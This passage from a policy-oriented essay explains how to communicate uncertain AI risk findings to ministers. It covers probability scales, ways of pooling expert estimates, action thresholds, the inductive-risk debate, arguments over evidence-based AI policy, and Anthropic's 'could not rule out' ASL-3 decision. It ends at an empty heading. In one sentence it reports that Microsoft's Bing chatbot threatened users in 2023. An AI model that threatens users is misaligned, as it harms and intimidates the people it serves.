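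The IPCC also has a convention that outside readers may misread: a likelihood stated without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. Evaluators who use the IPCC's likelihood terms without following this convention will imply that their evidence is stronger than it is.

American agencies have struggled more. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for probability and letters for confidence in its sources, but dropped the experiment. Later analysts used "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence without agreeing on what the levels meant. All the agencies based the levels mainly on the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The National Intelligence University observed that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It asked readers whether the agencies should improve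 the guidance, redesign the levels, replace them or leave them unchanged.

ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because senior readers had trouble telling them apart. "We have low confidence that the model is likely to complete the attack" could mean that the attack is unlikely to succeed or that the testing was poor. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "The model can probably complete the attack. Our confidence in that judgement is low, because we ran the test only six times, on one network." The reason for the low confidence is more useful than the label, because a minister can respond to it by asking for more runs.

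Sometimes an adviser passes on a raw output without anyone adding a judgement. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, argues that this happened with an influential March 2020 simulation of the pandemic. The modellers varied uncertain inputs, such as how infectious the virus was, but presented deaths inside the simulation as predictions about Britain. The simulation had no care homes or essential workers. Nguyen doesn't think a warning label would have been enough, because policymakers can't work out for themselves how far a simulation differs from the real country. In Nguyen's view, the modellers should have attached a level of confidence to each projection, or used their own judgement to adjust it, and said what they expected to happen and why.

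The people who built a model are better placed than a minister to judge what its output means for the real world. Some may object that this judgment adds opinion to an objective result, but somebody has to make it. Test scores need the same kind of judgment. Evaluators who report that "the model solved 45% of our tasks" should add a sentence on what they think it can do to a real network.

### How readers understand the words

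Scales work only if readers know them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some volunteers had no help, while others could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

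Without numbers in the sentence, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range. With numbers it was 41%. The middle answers show where the trouble was:

| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, word alone | Median reading, word and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

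Readers interpreted the extreme terms as less extreme than their official definitions. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Given only the words, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the official upper limit for "unlikely" is more than three times as high. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little, raising the share of readers whose whole range fitted the official one from about 6% to 13.5%. These figures exclude the phrase "more likely than not", which most people find easier.

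The 17% in the last row is odd because those readers were shown a figure below 10%. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may have confused people. Some volunteers may also have given their own view of the climate instead of the authors'. Either way, putting a number beside the word reduces misreading but does not eliminate it.

A much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and putting a number beside the word helped. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority put a "very likely" sentence at around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Numbers also brought readings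 in different languages closer together, which is useful for findings that several governments will share.

Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit what people already mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, complain that official word lists vary greatly and that few have been tested. They set the boundaries of the four terms to match American readers' everyday use. When they applied these boundaries to British and Australian readers, about 40% of readings were consistent, up from 26% under the IPCC's. Most readings were still inconsistent, so the sentence still has to include the numerical probability.

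These volunteers were members of the public, many of them students. Ministers' advisers may do better, though Kent's experience gives reason to doubt this, since the readers and writers of the 1951 estimate were professionals who handled such language every week. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's report of an early survey, later declassified by the CIA, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

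An analyst can show that an estimate is imprecise by giving a range. "Likely (60–75%)" is less precise than "68%" but far more informative than "likely". A range therefore addresses the usual argument for words, which is that numbers look too precise. The UK government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Budescu and colleagues found that readers respond to the width of the range. When the printed range was narrow, people's own ranges for "very likely" averaged 11 percentage points, compared with 23 when it was wide. Evaluators can therefore match the width of the range to their evidence and expect readers to notice.

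The wording of a small probability can also change how much readers think scientists agree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants and found that people who read that an outcome was "unlikely" thought scientists agreed less about it than people who read that it had "a small probability". An evaluator with a solid finding of a 5% risk should therefore write "there is a small chance (about 5%) that the safeguard fails". Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving the figure both ways, as a 5% chance of failing and a 95% chance of holding, because people judge a risk of dying more harshly than the matching chance of survival.

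A probability scale doesn't help if the event is vague. Two officials who both take "very unlikely" to mean 5% may still disagree about whether a model is very unlikely to give a terrorist "significant help". The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) requires British analysts to write judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability and a time limit. A claim about AI that meets this standard might read: "There is a 10–20% chance that, by the end of June, criminals will use this model to shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day."

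### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when almost nobody has any evidence. Lohn proposes using evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that gives two figures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between the two figures measures ignorance.

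In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. If you had to name a probability, you might choose 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen. Belief and plausibility converge as you see more sides, and they are equal once you have seen all six.

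An expert can express a view of a catastrophe as three shares that add up to 100%: evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Suppose two experts both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 25%. The first expert's shares are 25%, 75% and 0%, and the second's are 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Dividing the first share by the sum of the first two gives 25% in both cases. But the first expert claims to know the odds well, like a gambler with a fair die, while the second admits to knowing almost nothing. The plausibility of extinction, which is the first share plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

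This can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had a lot of evidence against it and the concerned group thought it had hardly any. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody had asked them the questions that would show whether this was so, but based on the reasons the groups gave, Lohn expects that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

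The arithmetic depends on choices that a minister won't see. Lohn's rule for turning the three shares into a probability assumes that the unknown part would split in the same proportions as the known part. If you split the unknown part evenly, the die's chance of showing a star rises from 33% to 42%, and the second expert's figure rises from 25% to about 50%. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, particularly when they come from combining conflicting expert estimates. Analysts may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice at it.

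A plausibility of 99.7% would also alarm most people, even though it means only that nobody has ruled the event out. For an urgent note, the most useful part of Lohn's proposal is two questions for policymakers to ask alongside the usual one about probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An adviser can answer both in plain words, without the mathematics.

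### Three experts, one number

Suppose a new model gets through five of the six stages of a simulated attack on a hospital network and stops at the last. An adviser asks three experts for the chance that it could carry out the whole attack without human help. They answer 1%, 10% and 60%.

The plain average of 1%, 10% and 60% is about 24%. A common alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so the three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. Their natural logarithms are −4.60, −2.20 and 0.41, which average −2.13. Converting that back into a probability gives about 11%.

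The methods differ because log-odds measure the distance between probabilities by the ratio of their odds. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by eleven, and so does going from 10% to 55%. Differences between small probabilities barely affect a plain average. If the most sceptical expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain average would fall from 23.7% to 23.3%, but the log-odds average would fall from 11% to 2.5%. If that expert said zero, the log-odds average would be zero whatever the others thought, so one overconfident person can override everyone else.

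The best way to combine experts' probabilities depends on where the experts got their views. If each has a different explanation of the evidence and any of them might be right, the plain average makes sense, because it is the probability you would get by trusting an expert picked at random. If they have studied the same evidence and differ mainly in how they weigh it, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no question with equally weighted experts means averaging their log-odds.

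Neither kind of average is right if the experts have separate evidence. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they had read the same articles, averaging their log-odds would give about 17%. But if each started from even odds and then found independent evidence against a catastrophe, their evidence together would be stronger than either one's alone, and the combined probability would fall to about 4%. A different rule, which treats the conflict between them as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Because the same two estimates can produce such different results, an adviser who wants to combine opinions has to find out what each one is based on.

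In the hospital case, asking the experts for their reasons would be more useful than averaging their estimates. The sceptic thinks the model lacks the skill for the last stage, while the expert who said 60% thinks a faulty tool stopped it. All three accept that the chance is about 60% if the tool was faulty and about 1% if it wasn't. The expert in the middle thinks there is a 15% chance that the tool was faulty, which gives an overall estimate of about 10% (15% of 60% plus 85% of 1%). They therefore disagree only about whether the tool was faulty, and an engineer could check that in an afternoon. All three would then agree on either about 60% or about 1%. No expert would give 24% or 11% after the check, and a minister who had received only one of those figures would not know that there was anything to check.

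Officials still need a single figure to compare many risks, to follow one risk over time, or to weigh a probability against the cost of acting. A single figure does least harm when the experts' estimates are close, say 8%, 11% and 14%, or when they differ because of small errors of judgement that tend to cancel out. When the estimates are far apart, the adviser should give the individual estimates and the method of averaging alongside the figure.

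### Collecting judgements before people talk

A group of experts asked for a number tends to give the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier versions of an estimate. They recommend that each person write down an assessment before the discussion begins, which takes little effort.

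*The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes structured expert elicitation as a way to draw out the uncertainty around experts' best guesses. The work feeds into the government's guidance on checking analysis. The best-known elicitation method is Delphi, which dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts separately answer the same precisely worded question and give their reasons. A coordinator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats, usually for two or three rounds.

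Anonymity in the Delphi method lets a junior engineer contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor back down. But people who see that their answers are far from the group's may move towards the group for that reason alone. If the answers converge without any new argument or fact, the final round is no more reliable than the first. The coordinator should therefore keep the first answers and ask anyone who changes theirs to say why.

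Other methods allow more conversation. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ, and then make second private estimates, which the coordinator averages. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Some methods also give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions with known answers.

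Wording and follow-up matter as much as the number of rounds. If Anthropic's staff survey on automated AI research had asked for a percentage, with a lowest and highest believable value, readers could have distinguished an estimate of 2% from one of 40%. The company's follow-up with the five people whose answers stood out also risked biasing the result. If a coordinator questions only the people on one side, only their mistakes will come to light, and the result will drift towards the other side. Asking everyone to explain their answers, or asking both the highest and lowest respondents, is fairer.

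When time is short, a coordinator can do most of this by email in an afternoon. The coordinator asks one question, collects private answers with reasons, shares one round of anonymous feedback and invites one revision. This takes slightly longer than a meeting in which everyone simply agrees.

### Consensus and minority views

Advisers have good reasons to want an agreed statement. A minister can't settle a technical dispute between specialists and may pick whichever advice is most convenient. Discussion also removes plain errors, such as a misread log, before they reach decision-makers. In an emergency, several agencies have to act together, which is easier if they start from the same account. Budescu and colleagues point out that critics of the IPCC have used its uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether, and critics can use published disagreement in the same way.

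One argument against seeking consensus is that agreed wording can hide disagreement. Members of Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" while holding odds from 20% to 80%. A group under pressure to agree will tend towards vague wording because everyone can accept it. The group usually drops the extreme views first, and with a dangerous technology those may be the ones a minister most needs to hear. If two of ten experts see a 30% chance of disaster and the others see 1%, "the risk is low" describes the majority view fairly but understates the danger. Oppenheimer and colleagues, cited by Budescu and colleagues, made a similar criticism of the IPCC in 2007. They wanted future assessments to put less emphasis on consensus and more on the possibility that the climate models are structurally wrong.

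Agreement among reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks when they have all relied on the same source. If ten reviewers rely on one developer's report, their agreement is closer to one independent judgment than to ten, because all ten will miss anything the report leaves out.

In the US, ODNI requires intelligence analysts to tell the people they serve about significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies. The UK government's intelligence rules require the same when departments can't agree. Neither rule obliges an adviser to report every doubt. A dissent belongs in the note if it would change the decision and rests on reasoning that other experts can examine. One person's unexplained unease should be left out, because giving it equal space would suggest that the field is divided when it isn't.

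Like any account of a disputed finding, a report of a minority view needs the reasons on each side and a way to settle the matter. It should also give the dissenter's probability and relevant experience. For the hospital test it could read:

> All three reviewers agree that the model completed five of the six stages, but they disagree about why it failed the last. Two think it probably lacks the skill. One of them puts the chance that it could complete the attack at 1%, the other at 10%. The third, who has tested hospital networks professionally, thinks a faulty tool stopped it and puts the chance at 60%. An engineer is checking the tool and will report by 5 p.m.

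This is also a consensus statement, since all three could sign it. They agree on the facts, on where their views differ and on how to find out who is right. Three people can usually agree on such a paragraph more quickly than on a number, because nobody has to concede.

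## When thin evidence is enough to justify a warning

A minister who reads that three reviewers put the chance of a successful attack at 1%, 10% and 60% still has to decide what to do. A warning or a delay can be justified before the evidence is solid, and even when an attack is unlikely, if the disruption it causes is small compared with the harm the attack would do. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen for the same reason, because the premium is small compared with the loss.

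### The action threshold

Say that acting costs *C*, whether or not the harm would have happened. If nobody acts and the harm happens, the loss is *L*. Acting in time prevents a share *e* of that loss, and the probability of the harm is *p*. The average cost of each choice is then:

- Doing nothing: *pL*
- Acting: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Acting is cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to:

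*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose that delaying a model's release by three months would cost £50 million but give hospitals time to fix their systems and so halve a £5 billion loss from cyberattacks. The threshold is 50/(0.5 × 5,000), or 2%. If the probability of the loss is 10%, doing nothing costs £500 million on average and delay costs £300 million. If it is 1%, the averages are £50 million for doing nothing and £75 million for delay.

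British intelligence analysts would call a 2% chance "remote". If a minister delays fifty releases that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, on average one of them will be. The fifty delays cost £2.5 billion in total, and delaying the dangerous release saves £2.5 billion. The policy breaks even, but the other 49 delays will look like false alarms afterwards.

Each measure has its own threshold. A private warning to hospital security staff might cost £1 million and prevent 5% of the loss, which gives a threshold of 0.4%. At a probability of 1%, the minister should therefore send the warning but let the release go ahead. The threshold for delay rises if delay would prevent less of the loss. If criminals could use a similar model from another company, so that delay prevented only 5% of the loss, the threshold would be 20%.

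The formula uses the probability of the harm, which is usually lower than the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. If there is a 10% chance that the model can carry out the attack and, if it can, a 20% chance that criminals would use it on hospitals, the probability to compare with the threshold is 2%.

Concern from a minority of experts can also justify action. If two in ten experts estimate a 30% chance of disaster and the other eight estimate 1%, the unweighted average is 6.8%, well above the threshold for delay.

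Confidence doesn't appear in the formula. As with the two risks of 10%, it matters mainly when the minister can wait for more evidence.

### Waiting for another test

Suppose the probability of harm is 3% and evaluators can run another test next week. The test flags 80% of the models that would lead to the harm and 10% of those that would not. A flag would raise the probability to about 20%, while a clean result would lower it to about 0.7%. Because the threshold for acting is 2%, the minister would act after a flag but not after a clean result.

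| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £150m |
| Delay the release now | £125m |
| Wait for the test, if acting next week would still prevent half the loss | £96m |
| Wait for the test, if acting next week would prevent only a fifth of the loss | £132m |
| Hold the release for one week at a cost of £5m, then decide | £101m |

The £96 million has three parts. The minister pays for the delay in the 12% of cases that the test flags (£6 million), still suffers half the loss when the test correctly flags a danger (£60 million), and suffers all of it when the test misses one (£30 million).

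If the release is a month away, waiting a week does almost no harm and the test is well worth having. If the release is tomorrow, a minister who waits for the test will have to withdraw a model that attackers have already used for a week. In this example, waiting is worse than acting now if withdrawal would prevent less than about 26% of the loss. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, acting next week may prevent none of the loss, and waiting would then be as bad as doing nothing. A short hold on the release is often the best choice near a deadline, because it does little harm and leaves time to act on the result.

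A test is also not worth waiting for if no result would change the decision. If the starting probability were 20%, a clean result would lower it only to about 5%, so the minister should delay either way. Officials who ask for more evidence should therefore be able to say which result would change their minds.

### Where the rule fails

The calculation requires a figure for the loss, and often nobody has one. If the £5 billion loss could be anything from £500 million to £50 billion, the probability threshold could be anything from 20% to 0.2%. It sometimes helps to start with the probability and calculate how large the loss must be to justify delay. At a probability of 3%, the loss would have to exceed about £3.3 billion, and an adviser may be able to judge whether it would without estimating the loss itself.

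Sometimes the probability is missing too. In *Following the Science*, Bradley and Roussos describe how British pandemic advisers offered plausible scenarios, mostly without probabilities. The government then based its decisions on a single "reasonable worst case". A minister who knows the possible loss but not its probability doesn't have enough information to choose a policy. Bradley and Roussos recommend that advisers report how the results vary across all the plausible scenarios, so that the minister can see how much the results depend on each assumption.

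A minister without probabilities could also choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule known as minimax. In the hospital example, the worst case is £2.55 billion with a delay and £5 billion without one, so a minister following minimax would delay the model however unlikely the attack is, and would do the same for every later model with the same figures. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had worked out when.

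The simple formula also ignores whether a step can be reversed. It compares two choices made once, so it leaves out the value of being able to change course. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot recall a model after they publish its weights. A minister should demand more reassurance before allowing such a release than before allowing one that the company can switch off. Restrictions can be hard to undo as well, for example if a small company runs out of money during the delay. The argument that losses average out over many decisions does not apply to a loss so large that nobody would be left to make the later ones.

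People also disagree about which losses count and how much. The developer bears the cost of the delay, while patients suffer if the hospital's computers fail. Bradley and Roussos note that any cost-benefit analysis of pandemic policy needs a monetary value for a reduced risk of death, and that the British government never made clear which figure it was using. Two ministers who agree on every probability can still have different thresholds because they value the losses differently, so an evaluator who writes that a model is "safe" has in effect chosen a threshold for both of them.

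### Should scientists judge how much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim inductive risk. They have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether scientists should weigh it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that they must:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
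2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Everyone would demand much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. Conventional statistical standards also depend on a judgement about how much error to accept. A researcher who uses the usual 5% significance level accepts a false alarm in about one of every twenty tests where there is nothing to find, and no fact about the world makes 5% the right figure.

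Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory finds no live virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The doctor needs to be surer that the batch is safe, so any single verdict from the laboratory will be wrong for one of them. The laboratory should instead give both of them the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide. Users of AI findings also need different levels of certainty. A 1% chance of a major attack may be enough for a hospital to disconnect an old server, but not for a minister to delay a release.

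Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and the evidence for that hypothesis could also be too weak. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have never refuted Jeffrey or answered the philosopher Isaac Levi, who objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

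The most influential of those defenders is the philosopher Douglas. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she mainly argues that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers can reduce both errors only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. They also have to decide which data to trust and how to interpret them, and policymakers never see most of these choices.

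AI evaluators also have to decide how to count doubtful cases. If a model clearly solves 90 out of 200 hacking tasks and arguably solves another 20, its score is 45% if they leave out the doubtful cases and 55% if they include them. Reporting a probability later doesn't remove that choice. Douglas limits the role of values, though. The harm a mistake would cause can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but it is not evidence that a claim is true or false.

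Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists can avoid such choices by making weaker claims. They can analyse the doubtful cases both ways and report a range, or state their assumption, such as "if we count the doubtful runs, the score is 55%." When they know very little, they can say so. Douglas had objected that a statement about uncertainty can also be mistaken. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which nobody in practice worries might be wrong. His underlying concern is that elected governments should decide which risks a country takes, rather than a handful of experts through their choice of method.

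Betz uses the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty as his example. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims for its readers. Evaluators face this problem when an estimate falls between two official terms, because one will sound more reassuring. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but reaches the same conclusion for science advisers by relaxing his assumption about how they must report results.

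Betz is right that evaluators can usually hedge more carefully than they do. But hedging can weaken a claim until it is useless, as when evaluators say only that a model "could assist attackers". Betz also concedes that scientists may lack the means to find every uncertainty and test how much it matters, and an adviser with only an hour certainly lacks them.

### An adviser with one hour

Suppose an adviser has an hour to write the minister a note on the hospital finding, which is due at noon. If Rudner is right, the adviser should first find out how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, because that determines how much checking is enough. In a five-minute call to the minister's office, the adviser may learn that the only decision today is whether to warn hospitals. A warning is justified at a much lower probability than a delay.

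Jeffrey's view implies that the note should give a probability and leave out words such as "safe" and "unacceptable". Following Douglas, the adviser would ask the evaluators which of their choices changed the result most, and include the answer in the note: "We counted 20 doubtful runs as successes. Without them, our estimate would fall from 3% to 2%." The minister needs to know this because the choice determines whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. In an hour, the adviser can follow Betz by varying the one or two assumptions that matter most, but not all of them.

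The adviser can also help with the decision without taking it over. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) proposes that advisers state values as separate premises, which they need not share, and prepare different packages of measures for different goals. Here the adviser could write that delay is worthwhile above 2% if the minister accepts the estimates of £50 million and £5 billion, and that a private warning is worthwhile even at 1%. A minister who thinks £5 billion undervalues patients' lives can then lower the threshold without questioning the science.

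The philosophers disagree about whether value judgements belong inside science, but nobody in the debate defends hiding them. The only option that all four views rule out is deciding privately that the evidence isn't strong enough and sending no note, which is what a hurried adviser is most likely to do.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice over AI policy as a whole, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to their assessment, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations.

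Waiting lowers *e*, the share of the loss that action can still prevent. But *e* is also low for a measure that officials design before they understand the problem, and if it is zero, no probability is high enough to justify the cost. For example, some governments decide which models need extra oversight by the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that this measure dated quickly because developers found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question.

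Better science alone would not remove the dilemma. Developers hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private, and a company that pauses to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anyone who tells a government to wait for the evidence should therefore be able to say who will produce it.

### The 2025 dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had used similar language when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Five of the researchers later co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) with Newsom's cooperation.

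Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these are cheap and produce information.

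They list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and Britain had adopted one, a government institute.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A highly committal policy has a large *C*, so it should need a higher probability than a register, which has a small *C*. Bommasani's group also wanted a register, incident reports and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in any of these. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments should force companies to produce evidence or rely on them to volunteer it.

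The best argument against delay starts with the fact that AI companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they find. A government that waits for evidence gives companies a reason not to look for it. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research while the harm continued. A good safety record is also weak evidence against a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Because AI capabilities improve within months and laws take years, a government that waits for a disaster before it starts may not have rules in place in time to prevent another.

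Those who fear needless restriction can point out that the threshold formula would justify restricting almost any new technology if the imagined loss is large enough. If an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of £100 trillion, a delay that costs £50 million and would halve that loss is worthwhile even when the probability of catastrophe is one in a million. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million for an event that has never happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of such risks mean little because no past data exist to check them against.

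Restrictions also hurt patients who would have been diagnosed earlier and hospitals that would have used the same model to find and fix their own weak points, and these harms are hard to count. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only when they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Officials also sometimes act on fears that prove unfounded, as in 1976, when the United States began vaccinating its population against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

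The objection about tiny probabilities is a good argument against permanent bans and licensing schemes that rest on speculation. It is much weaker against a register or an incident report, which the ordinary, well-documented risks of fraud and hacking already justify. Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of process rules negligible, since independent assessments take staff and time that small developers may not have. But people who want better evidence before they accept a burdensome rule have the most to gain from a lighter one that produces that evidence.

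### The "could not rule out" standard

Companies also have to decide whether to act on thin evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which required stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections are meant to prevent people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company said "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". An Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the company also had not ruled out that the lower standard would be enough.

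Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections for a model that had reached a danger threshold, or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. This reversed the usual burden of proof. When a rule requires evidence of danger, a developer can avoid safeguards by testing less. Anthropic's policy removed that option and gave a developer who wanted to drop the safeguards a reason to pay for better tests.

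The choice was easier to justify because the protections had fairly small drawbacks and the company could undo them. Anthropic had developed them before it knew whether it needed them. They included filters that check for help with extended weapons work but let through single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The company expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Users still got the model on launch day. Because the drawbacks were so small and many lives could be lost, even a very small probability of that harm was enough to justify the protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers did much the same in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop weapons.

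The same standard, that a danger could not be ruled out, would be a poor basis for an expensive measure. Evaluators can almost never prove that a model lacks an ability, so a government that banned every model whose dangers it could not rule out would ban nearly all of them. "Could not rule out" also covers both a 40% probability and a 0.1% one. When a developer uses the phrase, an adviser should ask for its best estimate of the probability and for the test result that would have ruled the danger out. If the developer cannot name such a result, the phrase describes the limits of its tests, and the minister can learn very little about the model from it.

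## How qualifications disappear on the way to a minister and the public

Unlike a minister, most people can't ask a developer what "could not rule out" means, because they hear about the finding third-hand. Each person who passes it on shortens the account and usually drops the qualifications first.

Suppose the evaluators had switched off the safeguards of the model that completed five of the six stages of a simulated attack on a hospital. They report the missing safeguards, the failed last stage and the possibly faulty tool. An adviser writes in the briefing note that the model completed most of a simulated attack on a hospital. The minister tells Parliament that AI can now carry out most of a hospital attack, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI can attack hospitals". Each version is close to the one before it, and nobody has lied, but a reader of the headline doesn't know that the attack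 was simulated, that the model had no safeguards, or that it failed the last stage.

Caveats are easy to cut because a sentence usually still works without them. A press officer with 100 words has to keep the finding, so the caveats are more likely to go. Each successive editor also knows less about the work. An evaluator knows that testing on a single network is a serious limitation, but a speechwriter may take it for a technical detail.

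The chance of losing a caveat grows with each person who passes a finding on. If five people do so, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, it has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of reaching the last reader. Someone who has seen only the shortened version can't restore what an earlier writer cut.

Lost caveats made the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war sound more alarming, but they can also make a finding sound too reassuring. A model that never deletes a file in 100 test runs might still do so about 3% of the time. If nobody passes on the number of runs, the minister hears only that the model doesn't delete files.

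### The certainty trough

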